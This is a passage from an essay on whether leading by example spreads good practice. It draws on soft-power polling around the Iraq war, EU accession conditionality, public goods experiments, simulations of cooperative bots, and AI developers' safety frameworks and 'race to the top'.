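Some people reject the message from the start. *Soft Power* (2026), an essay on Nye's ideas, points out that he treated the Middle East as a special case because soft power "depends on willing receivers". People there might admire American technology and culture and still detest American policies. Nye noticed something similar in Britain, France and Germany, where American films and music had become more popular over twenty years while American policies had lost support.

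Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), in *In Search of Soft Power*, argue that Nye's theory gives no way to tell whether that pattern supports or contradicts it. They think a leader deciding whether to join a war cares what voters think of American foreign policy but hardly cares whether they like Nike shoes. The leader can still ignore voters who don't care much about the issue, so Goldsmith and Horiuchi expect foreign opinion to matter most on salient issues, meaning those the public follows closely.

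### When the United States asked for help

Researchers had a good test in the years around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because the American government asked much of the world for several favours at once and its popularity varied widely from country to country.

Keohane and Katzenstein (2005), in *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism*, found surprisingly few signs that hostility towards the United States had damaged its diplomacy. All 26 members of NATO contributed to its force in Afghanistan, even though NATO was planning to take command of that force while crowds around the world were marching against the coming war in Iraq. Experts Keohane and Katzenstein consulted on trade and other areas did not think anti-American opinion mattered much there. European governments even accepted Paul Wolfowitz, widely regarded as an architect of the Iraq war, as president of the World Bank.

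They also compared a 2002 poll with a list of the 49 countries that the US Senate counted as supporting the invasion. In the typical democracy on the list, 72% of people had a favourable view of the United States, against 63% in the typical democracy not on it. The difference is small, and disagreement about the war could have lowered opinion of the United States, rather than low opinion causing the disagreement.

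Another test came when the Bush administration asked countries to sign agreements not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court. Judith Kelley found that, among the court's members, none of the 27 with a strong rule of law signed, compared with 21 of the 44 with a weaker one. Her analysis for Keohane and Katzenstein, which covered 36 countries with polling data, found that public opinion of the United States had no clear effect on whether a country signed.

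Keohane and Katzenstein suggest that most leaders won't give up a trade deal or a security partner just because their voters dislike Americans. But this kind of study can miss some effects. American officials may have stopped making requests they expected others to refuse, in which case the data would show no refusal. Distrust can also build up for years before it affects policy.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi studied some of the same issues and reached a different conclusion. They used Gallup International polls from June 2002 to May 2003, in which respondents said whether American foreign policy had a positive or negative effect on their own country. They split 58 countries into two equal groups by how favourable their publics were, then checked what each government did in 2003. They judged each issue's salience by newspaper coverage. The Iraq war got about ten times as many articles as the court,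 and usually more than twenty times as many as the United Nations General Assembly.

| Decision in 2003 | Less favourable publics | More favourable publics | Model's estimate as opinion improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Had an agreement in force shielding Americans from the court | 10% | 31% | 0.8% to 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes cast with the United States | 52% | 51% | 47.5% to 55.8% |

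The last column comes from a statistical model that holds eleven other factors constant, including trade, alliances and American aid. The column compares a country where critics of American policy outnumber supporters by 41 percentage points with one where supporters lead by 12 points. As Goldsmith and Horiuchi expected, opinion had by far its largest effect on the decision that the public was following most closely.

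A jump from 0.2% to 64.1% is hard to believe, though. Only 22 of the countries sent troops, and eleven controls are a lot for so few cases. The Netherlands sent troops even though Dutch opinion was close to the hostile end of the model's comparison, while Croatia sent none even though opinion there was close to the friendly end. The model also controls for NATO membership but not for wanting to join. Eight of the 22 countries, including Bulgaria, Romania and the three Baltic states, were waiting or hoping to become members, so their governments had a strong reason to please Washington whatever their voters thought. Goldsmith and Horiuchi report that Bulgaria's leaders hoped to win American support for joining.

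Turkey is more convincing evidence that opinion can matter. Its leaders wanted to cooperate and expected $26 billion in return for letting American forces use Turkish bases. But 66% of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, and members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to vote against the war. On 1 March 2003 parliament refused. Public hostility had outweighed the payment, on an issue that nearly everyone in the country was following. Keohane and Katzenstein accept that anti-American opinion may have been important in both Turkey and Germany, where Chancellor Gerhard Schröder campaigned for re-election in 2002 on a promise to stay out of Iraq.

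Spain shows how a leader can defy the public and be punished for it later at the polls. Spaniards viewed American policy even less favourably than Germans did, but José María Aznar's government sent troops to Iraq. His party lost the election of March 2004, three days after bombers killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, and the new government brought the troops home.

Even when allies help, admiration may not be the reason. Lawniczak (2021), in *Does U.S. Soft Power Translate into Foreign Countries' Support*, examined what French and German policymakers said publicly about joining American-led interventions in Kosovo in 1999 and against the Islamic State in 2014. Their ideas about their own countries' roles, or about the balance of power, explained the decisions better than American soft power did.

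The United States has since become much less popular. In early 2022, Diplomatic Courier's *Whatever happened to soft power*, an article by Nye, reported that it was more attractive than China on every continent except Africa, where the two were tied. In the Democracy Perception Index, a yearly survey of about 100 countries, positive views of the United States exceeded negative ones by 22 percentage points in 2024. In 2025 negative views led by 5 points, while China had a positive balance of 14 points. The Pew Research Center's 2025 polls were more favorable to the United States, but its ratings still fell in most of the countries surveyed. In those polls, more people still disliked China than liked it.

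Governments still gave way to many American demands in 2025. In June NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5% of national income on defence and related security by 2035, and in July the European Union accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. Fear of Russia also explains the defence pledge, and the EU wanted to avoid a higher tariff, so neither decision required anyone to like the United States. In Canada's April election, by contrast, Mark Carney's Liberals came from far behind in the polls at the start of the year to win after President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become an American state. This fits Goldsmith and Horiuchi's argument, because hardly any Canadian voter could have missed the issue.

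### Messages about how a country governs itself

Sending troops to Iraq was a way to help the United States, but it did not make a country more like it. A Turkish member of parliament could vote against the war and still want American-style courts. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in 19 countries on six continents that tested whether people come to prefer another country's political system after seeing it praised.

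According to The Diplomat's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), written by a member of the research team, the researchers randomly assigned 6,276 people to watch two videos from Chinese state media, two from the American government, one of each, or two about nature. The Chinese videos mostly presented results, such as falling poverty, new infrastructure and early success against COVID-19. The American videos praised civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

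Among people who watched the nature videos, 16% preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 54% of those who watched the Chinese videos and 32% of those who saw one from each country. For the economic system, the figures were 30%, 58% and 40%, respectively. The American videos had a much smaller effect, raising support for the American political system by 8 percentage points (Mazzocco 2023, *Chinese State Media Abroad*). One likely reason is that most people already preferred the American system.

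These figures make the shift in opinion look bigger than it was. The journal version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), reports that the average person moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. If many people start near the middle, a small shift can change which model a large share of them prefer. People also answered after watching only two videos, so the results cannot show how long the effect lasts.

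Some viewers may have admired a political system that China does not have. Mazzocco notes that in the group that saw only nature videos, 43% thought China was a democracy and 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech. The Chinese videos, which were accurate but obviously slanted, made viewers think China was more democratic. Someone who likes a government more because they wrongly think it is democratic has not learned from its example. An open demonstration would have included the bad years and the people who lost out.

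China's real achievements still seem to have been what persuaded people, and a more recent experiment points the same way. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some saw videos by influencers who praise China, some saw Chinese state media, and others saw unrelated videos. The influencers made people view China more favourably. State media had the opposite effect, at least among people who could skip videos freely. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised China's rating by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05.

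The most persuasive influencer videos featured modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state videos that did the most damage criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Because Incerti and colleagues tested real videos, they cannot separate the effect of the content from that of the source. The earlier study did not include Americans, who may have been quicker to take offence at a rival's state media. People's opinions moved, but none of the videos changed how many people took the only action the researchers measured, which was clicking to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings.

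Studying abroad lets people see much more of another country than a video does. Nye gives the example of Aleksandr Yakovlev, a Soviet official who studied at Columbia University in 1958 and later helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to liberalise. But about 50,000 Russians visited the United States on exchange programmes between 1958 and 1988, so one case does not prove much. The economist Antonio Spilimbergo tested the idea more systematically in *Democracy and Foreign Education* (2009), using records of foreign students from the 1950s onwards. Countries became more democratic after sending students to democracies, but not after sending them elsewhere. In 2017 the political scientists Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders educated at Western universities were more likely to democratise their countries.

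Neither study could randomize who went abroad. A government that is already opening up may let more students go to the West, and families who choose a Western university may have favored democracy to begin with. Spilimbergo's comparison between host countries helps account for the general effect of foreign education, but not for these differences in who goes where. It is also easy to find exceptions, such as Bashar al-Assad, who trained as an eye doctor in London and later ruled Syria as a dictator.

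Exchange programmes don't work purely by example either, since a scholarship is a gift from the host. It isn't strictly an inducement if the student owes nothing in return, but it may create gratitude as well as knowledge. Research on soft power often blurs the line between example and payment. In *Soft Power Today*, Singh and MacDonald found that rich, democratic countries attract more foreign students, tourists and investment, as do countries that give more aid. They count aid as a source of soft power, although Nye's definition excludes payments. The British Council, which promotes British culture abroad, commissioned the study.

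### What the European Union gained by offering membership

After communism collapsed, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe had rich democracies next door as an example. In 1993 the European Union also offered them membership if they met certain conditions, including stable democracy, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law, which eventually ran to about 80,000 pages. Eight of them joined in 2004, two more in 2007 and Croatia in 2013.

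Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, used case studies from many countries and policy areas to find out why governments adopted the EU's rules. They compared three explanations. Governments might have wanted the rewards the EU offered for adopting them. They might have been persuaded that the rules were right ("social learning"). Or they might have been unhappy with their own policies and adopted EU rules without any reward ("lesson-drawing").

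Rewards best explained why governments adopted EU rules. Before the EU offered membership, they copied its rules selectively. Afterwards, according to a later review by Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, they adopted rules mainly because membership depended on it. Where membership did not depend on a rule, governments were more likely to adopt it because they were persuaded it was right or thought it would work.

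The reward worked only if governments believed that the EU would admit them if they complied and keep them out if they did not. Democratic reforms also depended on how much a government stood to lose by complying. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group to start negotiations because of how its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was treating the opposition. Mečiar did not change his behavior, probably because fair rules threatened his hold on power. Slovak voters removed his coalition from office the next year, and the new government caught up fast enough for Slovakia to join with the others in 2004.

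Example may still have played a part. Membership was valuable because people could see that the countries inside the EU were rich and free, so the reward itself depended on admiration. *EU Accession Norms and Incentives* (2019) points out that the three explanations can also reinforce each other. Once a large reward is on offer, a government that would have copied a rule anyway looks the same as one that wants only the reward. The period before the offer gives some idea of what would have happened without it, but it was short, and new governments were busy building markets and parties from scratch. It is also unreasonable to expect any country to copy 80,000 pages of EU law out of admiration.

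*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* admits that, in the category of lesson-drawing, it "somewhat carelessly" combined learning, in which governments copied a rule because it worked, with emulation, in which they copied it because it seemed proper. The case studies therefore do not show how much countries improved by looking at results.

Membership also differed from an ordinary payment, because a country that turned it down while its neighbours joined could expect to lose trade and investment to them and end up worse off than before. Countries that will never join face the same kind of pressure. Schimmelfennig, in *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, lists imitation among the ways the EU influences outsiders, but finds that the size of the EU's market and its power to regulate that market generally matter most.

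Market pressure can work fast. In 2002 the United States passed a law that let it turn away ships that had recently called at ports without adequate security. The International Maritime Organization adopted a new security code that December. Keohane and Katzenstein report that within 18 months 86% of the world's ships and 69% of its ports met the new requirements, although these were intrusive and expensive. Over a similar period, evidence alone persuaded only a small share of the Brazilian mayors to adopt a cheap reminder letter. Most governments wanted safer ports anyway, so the American threat was not the only cause, but such speed seems unlikely without it.

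### What force can install

Force can remove a government faster than anything else, but it is less clear what force can put in its place. Jonathan Monten, who wrote the history of American exemplarism and vindicationism, later worked with Alexander Downes to test part of that dispute. *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) examines 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power overthrew a government and installed another.

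On average, these interventions did little to make countries democratic. Even when the intervening power held elections or set up new institutions, democracy was likely to follow only if the country was already fairly rich, had few ethnic or religious divisions, and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan after 1945 met these conditions much better than most countries that are likely to be invaded.

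Foreign powers may tend to intervene in countries where democracy would have failed anyway. Downes and Monten criticise earlier research for neglecting this problem and try to correct for it, though no statistical correction can do so completely. Their result supports the exemplarists more than the vindicationists. Outsiders could rarely build democracy where its foundations were missing, and countries that had the foundations might have become democratic without an invasion. That last point has limits, since Germans in 1944 could not vote the Nazis out, however well they understood democracy.

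Iraq did not meet the conditions in 2003. The United States defeated Saddam Hussein's army within weeks, but as *Soft Power* observes, it could not make Iraqis embrace liberal democracy or accept the occupation as legitimate. The invasion also damaged America's example. Nye notes that polls in spring 2003 showed a steep fall in the country's appeal abroad, though most critics blamed the Bush administration rather than America as a whole.

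Force, payment and example often work together after a major shift in power. In *Aftershocks* (2017) and an earlier article, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky linked sudden rises and falls among the great powers to waves of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century. The link held after he accounted for conditions inside each country and influence between neighbours.

Gunitsky thinks such shocks work in three ways. A victorious power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It can offer trade, aid and protection, as the United States did in Western Europe. And its success can convince people elsewhere that its system works. Gunitsky calls this third effect emulation, but part of it is learning in the sense used here, because people are responding to results. During the Depression of the 1930s, for example, Nazi Germany cut unemployment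 while many democracies struggled, and fascism gained admirers abroad.

Such successes are as hard to learn from as the harvest on the AI's farm. A country can win a war because it has more people and factories, and its system of government may have little to do with the victory. Germany's recovery depended heavily on rearmament, which was hardly an economic policy to recommend to other countries. Gunitsky's evidence therefore supports the idea that success attracts imitators, but gives little reason to think they copy the right thing.

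### Whether reforms last

Reforms that spread because of a sudden shift in power often collapse when the pressure eases. After the First World War, most of the new states of Central and Eastern Europe adopted democratic constitutions. By early 1938 Czechoslovakia was the only democracy left among them. Gunitsky argues that such reforms spread too far, because for a few years outside pressure produces democracies in countries where they have too little support to survive.

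American occupations had similar results in the Caribbean and Central America. US Marines trained new national forces in the Dominican Republic and Nicaragua, and the commanders of those forces, Rafael Trujillo and Anastasio Somoza, later used them to become dictators. In Afghanistan, after almost twenty years of occupation, the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, two weeks before the last American troops left. West Germany and Japan are the main exceptions.

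The EU's new members are a better test of whether reforms last when they were made for a reward, since a country that has joined has already received it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier were pessimistic at the end of their original research, because governments had often adopted rules only superficially. But Sedelmeier found in 2008 that the new members were obeying EU law better than nearly all of the old ones. His measure, the number of cases the European Commission brought against each country, would miss rules that existed only on paper, but the result still surprised people who had expected the new members to abandon the rules quickly.

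Democratic reforms did worse. Hungary had been one of the most successful candidates, yet after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, his government weakened the courts and the independent media. In 2019 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, stopped classifying Hungary as free. Poland's government took control of its constitutional court after 2015, and voters replaced that government in 2023.

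One likely reason for the difference is that the EU never stopped enforcing its market rules. The Commission can take a member to court, and firms in other countries complain if a government breaks the rules. The EU had much weaker tools for protecting democracy once a country had joined, although it developed stronger ones later. In 2021 its highest court fined Poland €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a body that disciplined judges. So the good record on market rules does not show that they would have survived without pressure. Governments may equally have kept them because they turned out to be useful, but the two explanations are hard to separate while the penalties remain.

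There is little direct evidence that states keep reforms they copied freely for longer than reforms they were paid or forced to adopt, though such evidence would strengthen the case for leading by example. The history of Chile's private pension system, which Latin American governments copied enthusiastically, is discouraging. The International Labour Organization counted 30 countries that had privatised their pensions wholly or partly between 1981 and 2014, and 18 of them had reversed course by 2018. These reforms weren't purely a response to Chile's example, because the World Bank had encouraged many of them with advice and money. Still, several governments had adopted the system because they admired it, and dropped it when it proved expensive or left too many people without an adequate pension.

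That was arguably a good outcome. A country is better off if it can abandon a reform that doesn't suit it, which is easier when aid or membership doesn't depend on keeping the reform. This also makes it harder to compare admiration with payment and force by how long reforms last, because some that lasted under pressure may have been ones people would have been right to drop.

### An AI that others want something from

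An advanced AI might develop treatments for diseases that no human laboratory could cure. If it supplied them only to countries that adopted its rules for hospitals, the EU's experience suggests that many governments would pass those rules within a few years. Some would comply only on paper, so the AI would have to keep inspecting them. If it gave the treatments to everyone and ran a few excellent hospitals where others could observe them, fewer governments would probably change their own rules, at least at first. But those that did would have some reason to think the new rules worked, and could drop them without losing the treatments.

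The studies of public opinion apply less well to AI. They mostly measured whether people would support a powerful state's wishes, while an AI that led by example would have no wish for others to support. It might still treat approval as a sign that it had taught people something. The 19-country experiment suggests that this would be a mistake, because two short videos led many people to prefer a government whose basic features they had got wrong, and an AI could presumably make more persuasive videos. To find out whether people had learned from its hospitals, an AI would do better to ask them what had gone wrong there than whether they approved.

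## Can an example sustain cooperation when selfishness pays?

A farmer who copies a better way of planting maize gets a bigger harvest. With many shared problems, copying brings no such reward. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so its neighbours can agree that the cuts worked and still do better by not copying them. In such cases, an example has to both show that something works and make others willing to bear the cost of doing it.

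Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In one version, four players start with 100 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by 1.5 and shares it equally among all four, even those who gave nothing. Each player ends with 150 tokens if everyone gives everything, and 100 if nobody gives. If only one player gives everything and the rest give nothing, the giver ends with 37.5 tokens and the others with 137.5 each.

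A player gets back only 0.375 tokens for each token they put in the fund, whatever the others do, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. A leader who gives first, in full view of the others, does not change these payoffs, but can recover the loss if the others respond by giving more. A leader who gives all 100 tokens loses 62.5 and gains 0.375 for every extra token the followers give in response. The leader breaks even if each of the three followers gives about 56 tokens more than they would have otherwise.

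### Why anyone would follow

One theory is that the leader knows more than the followers about what a project is worth. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, separates leadership from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily. A leader who benefits from the followers' work has a reason to exaggerate the project's worth, so words alone may not convince them. In Hermalin's model, as *Leading the Ignorant* summarises it, the leader visibly works harder when the return is high, which shows the followers that the project is worth their effort too.

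Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested leading by example with 192 students playing in pairs. Each player could keep 40 pence or choose a joint project that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal chances. Only the leader knew which amount it would pay. A follower who knew only the odds would expect 30 pence from joining and would keep the 40. But a follower who saw the leader join could rule out a return of zero, which raised the expected return to 45 pence and made joining worthwhile.

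Most of the students behaved this way. Followers joined 81% of the time when the leader had joined, and stayed out 92% of the time when the leader had stayed out. Contributions were about 50% higher than when followers could not see the leader's choice. But when both players knew the return, letting the leader go first had no effect on total contributions.

The theory partly suits an advanced AI, which would often know better than people whether a shared project was worth supporting. But the leader's example relied on the follower's ignorance. A follower who knew that the project paid 30 pence would have done better to keep the 40 and let the leader contribute alone. Because the follower didn't know, each player ended with 60 pence instead of 40. An AI that published everything it knew would lose this advantage. A gift is also convincing only if the giver gives up something, and people may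 not know what an AI gives up.

The other theory can apply even when everyone knows what the project is worth. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute to a shared good to the extent that others do. They might give 80 tokens if they expect the rest to give 80, and nothing if they expect the rest to give nothing. A leader who gives generously could raise these expectations.

*Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas* (Gächter and Renner, 2018) tested this by asking players what they expected others to give. The 2014 working paper, *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, gives the details. Ninety-six students at the University of Erfurt played ten rounds in 24 fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. In half of the groups, a randomly chosen leader gave first. The followers then guessed what the other followers would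 give, and earned money for accurate guesses. In the first round, followers expected one another to give more when the leader had given more, and they gave roughly what they expected others to give.

After that the leader mattered less. An extra token from the leader raised a follower's guess about the other followers' gifts by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token in those followers' average gift in the previous round raised it by 0.52. This makes sense, because followers were trying to predict one another and had now seen one another play. So a leader who starts with a small gift and becomes generous later will struggle to undo the effect of that first gift.

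Having a leader did not measurably increase giving. Players gave an average of 9.6 tokens in groups with a leader and 10.2 in groups without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Followers gave 1.6 tokens less than their leader on average, and leaders gave less as the rounds went on. But with only 12 groups of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### How much leaders raise giving

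Larger samples show that leaders usually help. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) combined data from 14 experiments with randomly chosen leaders. Players gave 38% of their tokens on average without a leader and 51% with one. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than their followers, which Gächter and Renner call the "leader's curse".

Leaders may still earn more by setting a generous example than by giving nothing. In the groups that kept the same leader throughout, followers gave about 9% of their tokens when the leader gave nothing and about 77% when the leader gave everything, according to a line fitted through the data. In the four-player game with 100 tokens, a leader who gave everything would end with about 124 tokens, compared with 110 for a leader who gave nothing. Followers of the generous leader would each end with 147. This calculation probably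 overstates the benefit of leading generously, because some leaders gave a lot only after their followers had been generous.

The gain also seems to shrink as groups grow. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's simplest estimate implies that a leader raises giving by about 17 percentage points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four, and almost nothing in a group of six. The last figure is uncertain because very few of the experiments used groups of six. It is still a reason to doubt that one actor's generosity will make a whole country more generous, since each person there sees millions of others as well as the leader.

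*Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020) lists six experiments in which leading by example had weak or statistically insignificant effects, including those by Potters and colleagues and by Gächter and Renner. In Yu and Kocher's own experiment, two members of each group got twice as much from the common fund as the other two, and leaders had only a small effect. Players seemed to disagree about what was fair, since equal gifts left some members richer, while equal earnings required some to give more. Members who gained less from the fund also gave less when they followed a leader who gained more. An AI's gifts might face the same problem, because people could reasonably say that an actor with so much more to give should not expect them to match it.

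Giving the leader some power makes a much bigger difference. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that leaders raised contributions, especially when they could exclude people. After each round, a leader with this power could exclude one member from the next round. The excluded member kept that round's tokens but got nothing from the fund. Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don’ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, compared some of these results with results from new groups under other arrangements. All the groups had four members, who each received 25 tokens per round.

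| Arrangement | Average gift over 16 rounds |
|---|---|
| No leader | 10.0 tokens |
| Leader who can exclude one member | 20.8 tokens |
| Leader who can reward one member | 14.2 tokens |
| Any member may volunteer to give first | 15.7 tokens |
| Same order of leaders as the volunteers, but imposed | 8.7 tokens |
| Leader who gives last | 10.9 tokens |

Leaders who could reward people did not raise contributions significantly more than leaders with no powers did. This suggests most of the gain under leaders who could exclude people came from the threat of exclusion rather than the example. Exclusion is a form of control, yet many players wanted it. After 16 rounds, they voted on whether to keep their leader, who stayed only if all four agreed. Of the groups whose leader could exclude people, 57% kept the leader, compared with 26% of the groups whose leader could reward people. Players may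 have preferred a limited power that they could vote to end over a good example that others exploited.

Groups also gave more when their leaders volunteered. Rivas and Sutter recorded who volunteered to lead in each round, then imposed the same order on other groups, which gave little more than half as much. An AI that gives because its makers programmed it to may look more like the imposed leader than the volunteer.

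### When the generous player is a machine

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people play the four-person game with 100 tokens alongside a bot, which the experimenters described as either a human or an AI. The bot gave everything in every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The final sample contained 236 people, who played ten rounds.

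The label made no detectable difference. People's average gifts in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5. More surprisingly, the bot's behaviour hardly mattered either. Under every arrangement, people started by giving about 40 to 50 tokens and ended by giving about 30 to 40, even when the bot gave all 100 every time.

This result is limited evidence against an AI leading by example, because players could not see what the bot gave. After each round, they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell whether a large total came from one very generous member or three fairly generous ones. Nobody knew the bot's strategy either. In the experiments where leaders raised giving, followers saw the leader's gift separately before they chose their own. Mutzner and colleagues think the label might matter more if people could identify what the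 AI gave. People were also in the majority in every group, and other researchers have found less cooperation when people believe that all their partners are machines. The stakes were also tiny, with 100 tokens worth about 7 pence.

Computer simulations suggest that the effect of visibly generous bots depends on how strongly people copy whoever earns the most. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, simulated players who either pay a cost to help a partner or refuse. From time to time, each player compares earnings with another and may switch to that player's behaviour:

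chance of switching = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* · *d*))

Here *d* is how much more the other player earned, and *β* is how strongly players copy high earners. When a selfish player meets a helpful one who earned one point less, the selfish player has a 47.5% chance of becoming helpful if *β* is 0.1, but a 0.7% chance if *β* is 5.

When *β* is low, AI players spread cooperation by helping everyone, because selfish players keep meeting helpful ones and often copy them. When *β* is high, hardly anyone copies a helper who earns less. AI players then promote cooperation better by helping only those who help others, which makes cooperation more profitable, but this works by inducement rather than example. The model assumes that the AI always recognises who is cooperative.

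Unconditional helpers can even reduce cooperation. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, placed simulated players on a grid where each dealt only with eight neighbours. Without bots, cooperative players could survive in clusters by helping one another. Bots that nearly always cooperated broke up these clusters when players strongly copied high earners, because selfish players next to the bots earned a lot and attracted imitators. Cooperation rose instead in a version where the bots chose at random each time. These bots sometimes acted selfishly, so they occasionally earned enough for others to copy them.

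These simulations probably understate what a generous example can achieve among people, because many people feel obliged to return a favour and simulated players do not. The simulations may describe companies better, since investors tend to reward whichever firm earns the most.

### AI developers and the race to the top

A developer that delays a new model to make it safer loses sales, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Anthropic has long argued that it can improve its rivals' conduct by staying among the leading developers and adopting good practices first, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". Rivals have to match a practice that employees and customers like, and Amodei counts it as a success when they do, even though Anthropic loses an advantage. The simulations give some support to this reasoning, because a careful firm that fell far behind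 would attract few imitators.

The best evidence for the strategy is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will need if they find them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in early 2025.

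Anthropic cannot take credit for all of this. The British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the evaluation group now called METR was also promoting the idea. As with the towns that banned smoking, some firms may have been responding to the same events rather than to one another. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large developers to publish frameworks, so the fact that rivals still have them is no longer much evidence of Anthropic's influence.

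Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work because of one. Here the other firms behaved like conditional cooperators. In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise said it might adopt some measures only if others did.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. On this view, pausing alone could leave everyone worse off. In the public goods game, by contrast, a lone giver loses 62.5 tokens but leaves each of the others 37.5 better off.

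Every firm can use this reasoning to excuse itself. If each waits for the others to stop, none will, just as nobody gives in a group where everyone expects the others to give nothing. A firm that warns about a danger while racing ahead also makes its warning less convincing, since a costly pause would show that it meant what it said.

The experiments partly support both arguments. Followers give less when their leader gives less, so when a firm known for caution withdraws a promise, its rivals may expect less of one another. But followers also watch one another, and by 2026 Anthropic had seen rivals make their safeguards depend on what others did. Keeping the promise probably would not have led any of them to pause, but nobody can know, because Anthropic never carried out a pause for them to follow.

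A firm in this position could promise to pause if its main rivals did the same and let outside inspectors check. It would lose little if the rivals refused, and the promise would give conditional cooperators the assurance they need. Anthropic partly did this in its revised policy, which separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But rivals can ignore a recommendation, and the groups in the laboratory gave most when their leader could exclude those who didn't contribute. Only governments have a comparable power over AI developers.

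## When does a good example fail or provoke a backlash?

The city with the safe streets could show its neighbours exactly what it did and still fail to improve them. One town might put up the same new speed-limit signs but never rebuild a junction. In another, drivers might get so tired of hearing about the city that they vote out the councillor who praised it. In a third, the only engineer might stop trying, having decided that nobody could match the city's staff. None of this would be the city's fault, and researchers have found versions of all three cases outside road safety.

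### Copying the look of success

The town with the new signs is an example of what *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls "isomorphic mimicry". It has copied the outward form of something that works elsewhere, but the copy doesn't do the same job. In biology, a harmless hoverfly mimics a wasp, so birds avoid it. A government ministry can protect itself in a similar way by following what experts call best practice instead of showing results, which are hard to get and may take years. If funders accept this, a manager who tries something new takes a risk for no reward, and staff learn to follow procedures whether or not anyone benefits.

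After violent unrest in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission paid for a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while about 800 cases waited and magistrates seldom visited. Mozambique reformed its public finances so thoroughly that it beat every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a scorecard designed by aid donors. Its laws and procedures averaged a B on that scorecard, but officials' use of them averaged a C. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

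Pritchett and colleagues also calculated how long weak governments would take to catch up if each country kept improving at its average pace since independence. On one scale, where Somalia's government scores 1 and Singapore's scores 10, Myanmar had gained at most 1.5 points in sixty years and needed another 7.5 to match Singapore, which would take 300 years. Across three such measures, the fifteen weakest countries would need an average of 672 years. Countries don't improve in straight lines, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they suggest that decades of adopting modern-looking institutions had brought those countries little of what those institutions were meant to provide.

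Much of this is evidence against paying governments to imitate others, rather than against leading by example. Donors rewarded ministries for looking modern, so the ministries had a reason to copy whether or not they admired those they copied. A government that copies on its own initiative and with its own money has less to gain from pretending, although it may still want to impress its voters.

The risk also depends on what is being copied. Pritchett and colleagues accept that some solutions, such as cheap vaccines, work well when other countries adopt them. A vaccine works in much the same way in any country, but a court or a school depends on thousands of people using their judgment every day, and a visitor can't copy that from an organisation chart. The visitor may be right that the courts work well but still copy the wrong part of them, which is a different mistake from that of the farmer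 who credits pits with what the AI's skill achieved.

### What happened to borrowed laws

Legal history gives a rough measure of how much the manner of copying matters. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, compared 49 countries that had not been socialist. They classed ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, as "origins" that had largely developed their own modern legal systems. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. They classed 11 of those as "receptive", either because they had adapted the law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles, and the other 28 as "unreceptive".

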